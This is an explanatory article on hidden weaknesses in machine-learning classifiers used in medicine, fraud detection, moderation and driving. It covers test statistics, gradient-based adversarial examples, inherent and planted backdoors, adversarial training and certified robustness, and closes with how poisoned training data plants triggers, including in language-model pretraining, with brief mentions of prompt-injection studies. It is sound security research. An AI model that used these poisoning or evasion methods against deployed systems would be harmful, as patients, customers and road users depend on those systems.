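# Dormant adversarial vulnerabilities in machine learning used in medicine, fraud detection, content moderation and driving

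## How can a model pass its tests and still carry a weakness?

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of cases with known correct answers. Hospitals use such models to read scans, banks to flag suspicious payments, online platforms to find prohibited posts, and carmakers to recognise road signs and pedestrians.

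A dormant vulnerability is a weakness that ordinary use and testing do not reveal, but that a particular input or a later change brings out. A model can have one and still get an excellent test score because of how developers train and test it.

### Training and testing a classifier

Many of the models in these sectors are classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) uses road signs as an example. The developer first picks an architecture, a family of mathematical functions with adjustable parameters. Training then sets the parameters to make the prediction error small over a large collection of photographs, each labelled with its correct class, such as stop, yield or speed limit. The finished classifier in effect divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for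 each class. The borders are only roughly right because the examples and the family of functions are limited and the optimisation is imperfect.

Developers hold back part of the data during training and then test the model on it to estimate how well it will do on new photographs. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, explain the reasoning behind it. For a model f, a test input x and its correct answer y, the loss ℓ(f(x), y) is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The test error is the average loss over the test set. The clean accuracy is one minus the test error, which is the share of untampered inputs the model gets right. But developers want to know the expected error, the average loss over an endless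 supply of new cases.

The test error is a sound estimate of a model's expected error on new cases if three conditions hold. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out testing on data used to train it. The test examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the new cases, meaning the same kinds of input in the same proportions. There must also be enough test examples.

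In practice, the data a model receives in use often comes from a different distribution than its training data. This difference, called distribution shift, can have a mundane cause. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot note that a sign classifier may do badly simply because the car has a different camera from the one that took the training pictures.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that how much a model's performance suffers when the data shifts can depend on chance. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random numbers that started the last stage of training. The ten had similar scores on the standard test set of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their scores spread further apart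 than the smaller sample would explain (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between stated probability and observed frequency) on all four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

A general-purpose image classifier behaved similarly. Across fifty retrainings, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues call such a training process underspecified, because it can produce many different models that pass the test equally well. A hospital that installs one of the ten retinal models has in effect, without knowing it, picked at random among models that differ in ways the test doesn't show.

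### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Even if the distribution never changes, a finite test leaves room for rare failures. The size of that room is easy to work out. Suppose that a model fails on a share p of ordinary inputs. The chance that it passes n randomly drawn tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Set n at 3,000 and the chance at 5%, and solve for p:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

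A model that fails more than about one time in a thousand would pass all 3,000 tests less than one time in twenty. Passing them all therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate on similar inputs is below about 0.1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact formula for medical trials. For samples larger than about 30, 3/n closely approximates the exact limit, where n is the sample size, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

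Drug-safety specialists rely on the rule when a trial finds no case of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that finding no cases in a trial does not prove that the treatment never causes the effect, and the same caution applies to software.

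Srivastava (2026) shows in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a tester needs about 3/ε random tests for a 95% chance of meeting a condition of frequency ε at least once. Suppose the condition is a particular sticker in a particular corner of a road sign, and it occurs in one ordinary input in ten million. A 95% chance of meeting it would take about 30 million random tests, and a run of 3,000 has a 0.03% chance of including it. An attacker who has discovered the sticker's effect will put it on the sign every time. The 0.1% limit gives no protection against this, because it describes an average over inputs that occur naturally, and the attacker chooses the input deliberately.

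Test conditions can differ from real use even when no one intends harm. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A buyer in a snowy region would drive it in snow on nearly every trip.

Random testing can take many thousands of trials to expose a rare failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested controllers that keep a simulated humanoid on its feet. The controllers had trained for over 300,000 attempts, and random testing took a median of about 110,000 to produce one fall. At that rate, by the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires about 330,000 trials, more than the training took. The researchers then used records from earlier versions that fell more often to predict which starting positions were dangerous, and tried those first. The median dropped to 33 trials,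 and for a simulated racing car it dropped from 1,000 to 5.

Random testing takes even more effort on real roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars crash less than once per 100 million miles, a manufacturer would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a crash.

Directed search worked so well for Uesato and colleagues because the earlier versions failed in ways related to the final one. But Srivastava proves that if the failing inputs are scattered as though at random, a tester who sees only the model's answers and makes m queries has at most an m × ε chance of hitting one, whatever the search strategy. Real weaknesses probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

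### Testing with hostile inputs

Developers can also test with hostile inputs, and clean accuracy, which is measured on ordinary inputs, is a poor substitute. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the security vendor Enkrypt AI, compared seven models that choose from a fixed list of answers, such as which queue a customer's complaint should join. The tests used a form of prompt injection, an attack in which somebody places text in the material that a language model processes, so that the text steers the model's output against the operator's intentions. Models with almost the same clean accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points in attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

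Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that attacking a model gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs it fails on, while security requires an upper bound. A tester who finds ten failing inputs knows that at least ten exist, but not how many more there are. A model that withstands a quick method of generating hostile inputs may well fail against a slower, more thorough one.

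Only verification, a compelling argument that a model behaves correctly across a whole range of inputs, could put an upper bound on the model's failure rate. The methods that Goodfellow and Papernot surveyed covered a small neighbourhood around each chosen input, and nobody can list in advance every input whose neighbourhood should be checked.

Average scores on attack tests can also mislead. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that a model still gets right. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. Results also depend on the route of the attack. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested language models that operate software tools by delivering the same hostile text through a tool's output and through its description. The two routes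 produced different security rankings of the same models, with inversion rates between 38.5% and 57.7% across four areas of work. A buyer who picked the safest model on one route might therefore get one of the weaker models on the other.

### Where dormant weaknesses come from

Some weaknesses arise in normal training, without an attacker. A model learns only approximate boundaries between classes, so it puts some inputs in the wrong class, and an attacker can search for those inputs. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong.

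Attackers plant other weaknesses. They can install a backdoor by tampering with the training data (data poisoning) or with the model on its way from a supplier. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a chosen pattern or phrase.

A later change can also expose a weakness that did no harm before. The ten retinal models already differed when their training ended, but the differences became visible only with a new camera. A software update or a new group of patients could have the same effect.

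These origins can combine when a system keeps learning from new data after its release. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records three cases in which attackers relied on this and poisoned or tried to poison a released system. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in under 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. In the third case, somebody submitted doctored ransomware samples through a virus-sharing platform, which led the malware-checking service VirusTotal to misclassify that ransomware family.

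Programmers can fix an ordinary software bug by finding the faulty lines of code, correcting them and sending out a patch. A model can have a dormant weakness even if its code is flawless, because the weakness lies in the parameters that training produced, so there is usually no faulty line to correct. According to *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), conventional attackers target network endpoints, operating systems and login credentials, and defenders respond with firewalls and patches. Attackers of machine learning instead work through training data, learned parameters and the inputs to the finished model.

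Machine learning systems also have many ordinary bugs. Foundjem and colleagues found that the most common flaws in the code repositories they examined included buffer overflows and poor input checking.

A dormant weakness also differs from random error. Every classifier makes scattered mistakes on ordinary inputs, and clean accuracy measures how often, so a model with 99% clean accuracy errs on about one ordinary input in a hundred. A dormant weakness causes failures under a particular condition. These failures cluster wherever the condition holds, and anyone who can create the condition can cause them at will. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because an attacker who happens on an ordinary mistake can exploit it by submitting the same input again.

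### Threat models

How much a weakness matters depends on who could exploit it, and with what means. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For predictive models, which include classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks along these lines:

| Question | Categories in the NIST taxonomy |
|---|---|
| At what stage does the attack happen? | Training, or deployment (the finished model in use) |
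| What is the goal? | Availability breakdown (users lose timely access), integrity violation (wrong answers that suit the attacker), or privacy compromise (a leak about the training data or the model) |
| What access does the attacker have? | Control of training data, of the model's parameters, of inputs at deployment or of source code; the ability to send queries; and, as a restriction, whether the attacker can set the labels on training data |
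| What does the attacker know? | Everything about the system (white-box), part of it (gray-box), or little or nothing beyond its answers (black-box) |

An evasion attack targets a finished model through its inputs and needs no access to the training data. A backdoor attack normally requires influence over both training, to plant the trigger, and the inputs the model later receives, to present it. White-box access is a strong assumption, which testers adopt mainly to see how a system performs against the worst possible opponent. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse as an attacker's goal, meaning getting around the developer's safeguards.

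The taxonomy leaves out failures that involve no attacker, such as plain inaccuracy, so it doesn't cover the car that fails in snow. NIST planned to revise the document every year, but as of early December 2026 the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues was still the latest.

A hypothetical attacker from each sector illustrates the scheme. In medicine, a clinic that profits from a costly treatment could alter scans before an insurer's diagnostic model processes them. This is an integrity violation at deployment, and the attacker controls the image but sees only the model's answer. A card thief who wants a bank's deployed fraud detector to pass a payment can choose the amount, shop and time but cannot change the cardholder's history, and learns about the detector only from approvals and refusals. If a moderation filter keeps learning from new posts, a spam network that wants its posts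 to stay online could attack at the training stage, without inside knowledge, by flooding the filter with misleading examples. A vandal who wants passing cars to misread a stop sign can put stickers on the sign but cannot touch the camera or the software. The vandal has white-box knowledge if the carmaker built its system on a model with published parameters.

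## Why do ordinarily trained models contain weaknesses that nobody planted?

A model that reads an image combines thousands of input values, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in its answer. The arithmetic is simplest in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the products to get a score, and compares the score with zero.

### How small changes add up

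Suppose that a linear classifier reads a scan of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and reports disease when the score is above zero. A healthy patient's scan scores −0.6. An attacker may change each pixel by at most e = 0.01, a hundredth of the range from black to white. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change then adds e times the absolute value of that pixel's weight:

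change in score = e × (sum of the absolute weights) = e × (number of pixels) × (average absolute weight)

If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the score rises by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0, from −0.6 to +0.4. The classifier then labels the scan as diseased, although it looks the same to a doctor.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel were made brighter or darker at random, the effects on the score would mostly cancel out. With equal-sized weights, the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundred times less than under attack. A tester who adds random noise to the scans would therefore be very unlikely to find the weakness.

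In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tried the attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read digits altered that much.

Deep neural networks pass the input through many layers of calculation, so a pixel has no single fixed weight. But someone with white-box access can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the network's error grows as each pixel changes. Over a short distance, the gradient does the job of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues called the resulting attack the fast gradient sign method:

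x′ = x + e × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct class, θ the network's parameters and J the error measure used in training. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel's effect is positive or negative. With e = 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changing the pixels of one colour photograph by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store was enough to change a large network's classification. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

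### Why attacks carry over to other models

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, which is called transfer. Attackers therefore do not always need access to their target to develop an attack. They can train a substitute on similar data, make adversarial examples for it, and submit those to the real system.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks from different random starting points and combined their predictions. The combined model misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples aimed at the whole group and 87.9% of those aimed at just one member, so averaging over several models gave little protection.

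Altered inputs can also transfer between different kinds of model, often causing the same error in both. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights tends to line up with another's.

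### A flaw in the model or a property of the data?

Researchers disagree about why trained networks are so vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to linearity. Developers favour almost linear network designs because they are easier to train, so the sum above applies to them too.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption. Many networks are built from linear pieces, so it is possible to count the pieces between an image and its altered version. The two images lay on different pieces, and the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the theory, in which the network is exactly linear between the two images, but not a looser version, because many small pieces can still slope the same way. Either way, linearity explains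 how small changes add up, but not why training produces weights that an attacker can use.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of these weaknesses in the data. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from the input x. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, meaning it tends to indicate the correct class. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a faint texture that people never notice counts as much as a tail or an ear if it predicts the class equally well.

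To test whether such features help, the researchers built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each image, they picked a new class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new model on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

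| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed version is the harder test. If every dog image is labeled "cat", the visible features are consistently paired with the wrong class, and a model that relied on them would do badly on normal images. The new models still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so they must have learned from the faint alterations.

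In a converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by an attack-resistant model, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly resistant model. Their theory also explains why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the relabelled images were also the most easily fooled by attacks made for the original model.

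Several replies have narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh showed that some visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled set and accounts for a little of the resulting accuracy. Leakage can't explain the result with fixed labels, because the visible features there are misleading. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new model learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that non-robust features need not be the only cause.

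Other papers question what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

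The dispute matters for repairing a model. Retraining might remove a blind spot specific to one set of weights, but a pattern that helps predict the right answer will probably come back whenever someone trains on the same data. Suppressing that pattern may reduce accuracy.

### Backdoors in models that nobody tampered with

The attacks described so far compute a separate change for each image. A backdoor trigger is more convenient for an attacker because one pattern works on nearly every input. In the Purdue-led study *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched for such patterns in models that nobody had poisoned.

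They downloaded 54 normally trained models from trusted sources, 40 that classify images and 14 that process text. They used 20 known kinds of planted backdoor, including coloured patches, image filters and inserted words, as a guide to what might exist. For each kind, an optimisation program searched for a trigger of the same form that would make a model assign inputs to a chosen class. They counted a trigger only if it was no larger than the planted one, as a rough way to ensure that a person would still classify the input correctly. The search for most image triggers needed only 100 to 300 sample images.

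The researchers found 315 inherent backdoors, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard photograph classifier assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the chosen class. The planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable classify about 90% of positive reviews as negative.

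Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best patches worked on 88.31% of images on average, while triggers that subtly warp the picture worked on 31.50%. Triggers that replace half the image with part of another had the highest average, 99.95%, but this is little evidence of hidden weaknesses, since a person might also be unsure how to label such an image.

Tao and colleagues think the training data are the main cause of these weaknesses. Triggers found on three models usually worked more than 70% of the time on models of other designs trained on the same data. In another test, they trained three models on random 80% samples of one dataset, and triggers made for one model worked on the others between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time. Any two of these samples share most of their images, which weakens this second result as evidence. Model design also matters. Triggers found on a conventional image network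 rarely worked on a vision transformer, a newer design.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI programme on detecting planted backdoors, gives a more cautious picture. The evaluators first looked at clean models that at least half of the competing teams' detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the twelve rounds examined. They tended to have had stronger adversarial training, a defence described below, though not in every round. A false alarm doesn't prove that a model has a weakness, so the evaluators then attacked the models themselves.

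They optimised patches against clean and poisoned models that classified computer-generated traffic scenes, using three patch sizes and two positions, and repeated each attack from five random starts. Large patches worked on both groups, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign itself, which resembled the planted triggers, were less reliable. Excluding those that rediscovered a planted trigger, none succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time. Plain black patches and random noise usually did much worse than optimised patches, so covering part of the sign does not explain the effect.

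The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different conditions. Tao and colleagues allowed many forms of trigger and mostly tested models without special defences. The TrojAI evaluators copied one form of planted trigger and used models with varying amounts of adversarial training. The results suggest that trigger-like weaknesses are common in clean models, but that their strength depends heavily on the model and on what the attacker is allowed to change.

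Reese and colleagues also trained a model on over a million satellite images and tested whether its error rates depended on the circumstances in which a picture was taken. Its errors on military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times (a z-score of −14.3, far beyond what chance would explain in a single comparison). However, the researchers had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme, and they call the analysis exploratory. An attacker who found a reliable pattern of this kind could exploit it without altering the image. The chapter on "natural" trojans in large language models offers no comparable evidence, because its experiments used deliberately poisoned models.

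### Adversarial training and its price

The most studied defence is to train on attacks. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current version of the model and adjusts its parameters so that it classifies the altered inputs correctly. Formally, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max J(θ, x + δ, y), taken over all permitted changes δ

Ordinary training minimises the error on x itself. Taking the maximum trains the model on the change to x, within the limit, that raises the error most, and finding that change for every training image takes a lot of computation.

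In the early experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more, as expected from the coin-toss calculation. The 17.9% figure applies only to the quick one-step attack.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a tougher standard test called AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods. The leaderboard lowers a model's score when somebody finds a better attack. In its main ranking, the attacker may change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, about 3% of the range. The scores below are from April 2026.

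| Model | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of the leaderboard, published in 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading model still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, and the list has no entry published after 2024. Progress is slower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model correctly classifies 75.22% of clean images and 42.66% of attacked ones.

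The first table row understates how much clean accuracy models lose when they are trained to resist attacks. It shows a loss of about one percentage point, but the leading model had an extra 300 million synthetic training images, and the ordinary model in the table is far from the best available. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Where a figure existed for an ordinary model of exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 under the 8/255 limit, and 8.5 on ImageNet under a 4/255 limit.

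The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5% accuracy on untampered images. The most robust model makes about twelve times as many mistakes on them, so a user who is seldom attacked would be worse off with it. A model doesn't always have to lose accuracy to become robust, since Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple artificial task on which a model can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

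Even an ideal defence would not score 100% on this test. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which also produced the leading model, found that people label only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. In the rest, the attack has changed the small image so much that its original label no longer fits. The researchers project that models will also level off near 90%, however much computing power developers use.

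Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Tao and colleagues tested five photograph classifiers trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image. Patch triggers still worked more than 70% of the time on the classifiers with milder training. On the most heavily trained one, the trigger had to exceed the size limit to work, but that model's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 56.13%, against 75.80% for an ordinary model.

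Training on the triggers themselves lowered clean accuracy less, by about two points on one CIFAR-10 model, and cut the success rate of patches from 94.99% to 26.93%. The half-image triggers still worked every time.

### Why so many defences failed

Many published defences looked strong because their developers tested them with attacks that those defences happened to obstruct. A gradient attack uses the model's gradient to find small changes to an input that fool the model. If a defence flattens or scrambles the gradient, the attack stalls, even though such changes still exist.

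An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker might replace the obstructing step with a smooth approximation, search using only the model's outputs, or attack a similar model and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Better attacks have broken even defences that their developers had tried to test adaptively.

RobustBench records several such corrections:

- Four defences from 2019 and 2020 have clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, but robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%.
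- A defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer scored 18.50% on the standard test. Repeated restarts and an attack that uses only the model's answers brought it down to 7.40%.
- A defence built on top of an adversarially trained model scored 71.28%. Attacks transferred from the underlying model reduced this to 64.20%, below the 66.56% that the underlying model achieves by itself.
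- A method called MeanSparse scored 75.28%, which would have put it first. An attack that used a smooth approximation of its added step cut the score to 73.10%, and it is now second.

A standard test allows fair comparison between models, but an adaptive attack can expose a weakness that the test misses. RobustBench therefore treats the two as complementary. It counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness and says it is still unclear which approaches really work. Any robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper limit, because a later attack may lower it.

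### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input below a stated size will alter a model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

Randomised smoothing is a way to obtain one for almost any classifier. The operator makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common answer. Moving the original input a short distance barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the vote cannot swing far. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far the input can move before the winner could change:

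R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

R is the certified radius. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, p₁ is the probability that the model assigns a noisy copy to the winning class, and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the two points are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

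The radius is a straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. In the scan at the start of this section, the attacker changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, a distance of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1.0. A radius of 0.64 would not rule out that attack. If the winning class had a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up 0.01, the radius would be about 1.16, and the attack could not change the answer.

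The operator has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, which limits the radius. If 3,000 noisy copies all land in the same class, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the class's probability is at least about 0.999. With σ at 0.5, the largest radius this supports is about 1.5. More noise can extend the radius, but it also hides detail, which tends to reduce accuracy. The operator must also run the model thousands of times for each certified answer.

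The guarantee covers only changes within the radius, and it doesn't establish that the original answer was correct. A visible patch is usually far outside that radius. Changing every colour value in a patch of 22 by 22 pixels by half its range amounts to a distance of about 19. Some certification methods are designed for patches. They cover parts of the image and check whether the answer stays the same. When Tao and colleagues tried a leading method of this type on their inherent backdoors, it certified 0.20% of images with patch triggers and none with the other triggers tested. Many of these other triggers spread over so much of the picture that a mask large enough to hide them would also hide the object.

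Other methods derive a guarantee from the network's own calculations instead of from noise. One such model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% under the 8/255 limit and 32.64% accuracy against the best known attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

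## How is a hidden trigger planted in a model?

An attacker who can influence a model's training can pick a trigger in advance and train the model to respond to it, instead of searching the finished model for a weakness. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the basic method. In its example, a customer pays an outside firm to train a neural network. The customer chooses the architecture, keeps a private test set, and accepts the model only if its accuracy on that set, which does not contain the trigger, reaches a target.

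A dishonest trainer then has two goals. The model f must pass the customer's test, and it must give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present:

clean accuracy of f ≥ a*, and f(T(x)) = t

Here T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, and t is the label the attacker wants, which may differ between inputs.

Ordinary training on a doctored dataset serves both goals at once. The trainer copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the label t and mixes them in with the rest. Training then minimises

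(sum of J(θ, x, y) over the clean examples) + (sum of J(θ, T(x), t) over the poisoned examples)

where J is, as before, the error on one example. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has added or altered. Researchers count it in images for an image classifier, and in documents or tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) for a language model.

Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, using a bright pixel or a small pattern in one corner as the trigger. In one version, they trained the network to read every marked digit as the next one up. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained only on clean digits, and it gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked digits. Some filters in its first layer appeared to specifically detect the trigger.

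They then trained sign detectors on a dataset of 8,612 images of American traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored models misclassified between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model without a backdoor. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A tester who checked each class separately might have noticed this drop.

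### Why clean accuracy hardly moves

Suppose a dataset holds 50,000 photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes, one of which is "cat". An attacker takes 500 photographs, spread evenly over the other nine classes, puts a small yellow square on each and relabels it "cat". The poisoning rate is 500/50,000, or 1%.

Without the square, the false labels would have little effect. About 56 dog pictures would be labelled "cat" and 4,944 "dog", so the model would fit the data best by predicting "dog". But all 500 pictures with a square are labelled "cat", so the model can fit them by learning a separate rule for the square, which doesn't affect pictures without one. An ordinary test set contains no squares, so testing never triggers the rule. The model can still learn the ten classes from the 49,500 correctly labelled pictures.

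Poisoning a larger share of the training data makes the backdoor more reliable but lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the error on marked digits fell and the error on clean digits rose as the share of marked images grew. The attack worked when marked images made up 10% of the training set. Later attacks on larger models have worked with far smaller shares.

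### Patches, patterns, objects and phrases

A patch is easy to add, but a person looking at the picture can see it. A blended trigger is a pattern mixed faintly into the image. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), researchers blended pictures of glasses into training photographs at 20% strength, which made them hard to notice, and then used clearly visible glasses to set off the backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 97.5% and 98%, about the same as after clean training. The number of poisoned samples needed depended heavily on the pattern, with black-framed glasses requiring ten times as many as purple sunglasses to reach the same success rate.

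Everyday objects can also serve as triggers. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven objects as triggers for face recognition, using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers. Carefully configured attacks were highly successful, and four leading defences against digital triggers did not stop them. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes attacks in which a traffic cone misleads a lane detector and a shop-bought T-shirt misleads an object detector. In the lane detector attack, the attackers poisoned its training data with digitally altered images, and real cones then set off the backdoor.

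A real object used as a trigger looks different from each distance and angle. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that a backdoor trained with a fixed trigger works far less well if the trigger's position or appearance changes. Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Scaling the trigger to the size of each sign in the training pictures may have helped. However, a single photographed sign is weak evidence that physical triggers work reliably.

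In text, a trigger can be a word, a phrase or a string of odd characters. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, distinguish rare strings from ordinary ones. An attacker has to place a rare string where the model will read it, such as on a web page, while an ordinary string turns up without the attacker's help. The paper's example of an ordinary string is any file path that contains a particular company's name, which the company's staff would type at work.

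### Poison with correct labels

Anyone who looked through the doctored photographs in the example above would find dogs labelled "cat". Researchers call this dirty-label poison. Clean-label poison keeps the correct label, so the attacker can add the yellow square only to pictures of cats. This makes the trigger harder to plant, because a model can recognise those cats without the square and is therefore less likely to learn to associate the square with the label "cat".

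*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a way to avoid this problem. The researchers first altered the pictures so that a model found them hard to classify but a person still saw the right object. They then added the trigger, which became the easiest clue to the label. Another technique, feature collision, alters a picture so that the network represents it internally in much the same way as a chosen target from a different class. A model trained on the altered picture then wrongly puts the target in that picture's class.

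Clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), but the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a 2023 clean-label attack that often succeeded at very small poisoning rates. Correct labels help the attacker only if someone inspects the data, and no one can inspect every item in a dataset of billions.

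### How many documents does it take?

In the first stage, called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, to plant a trigger. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text.

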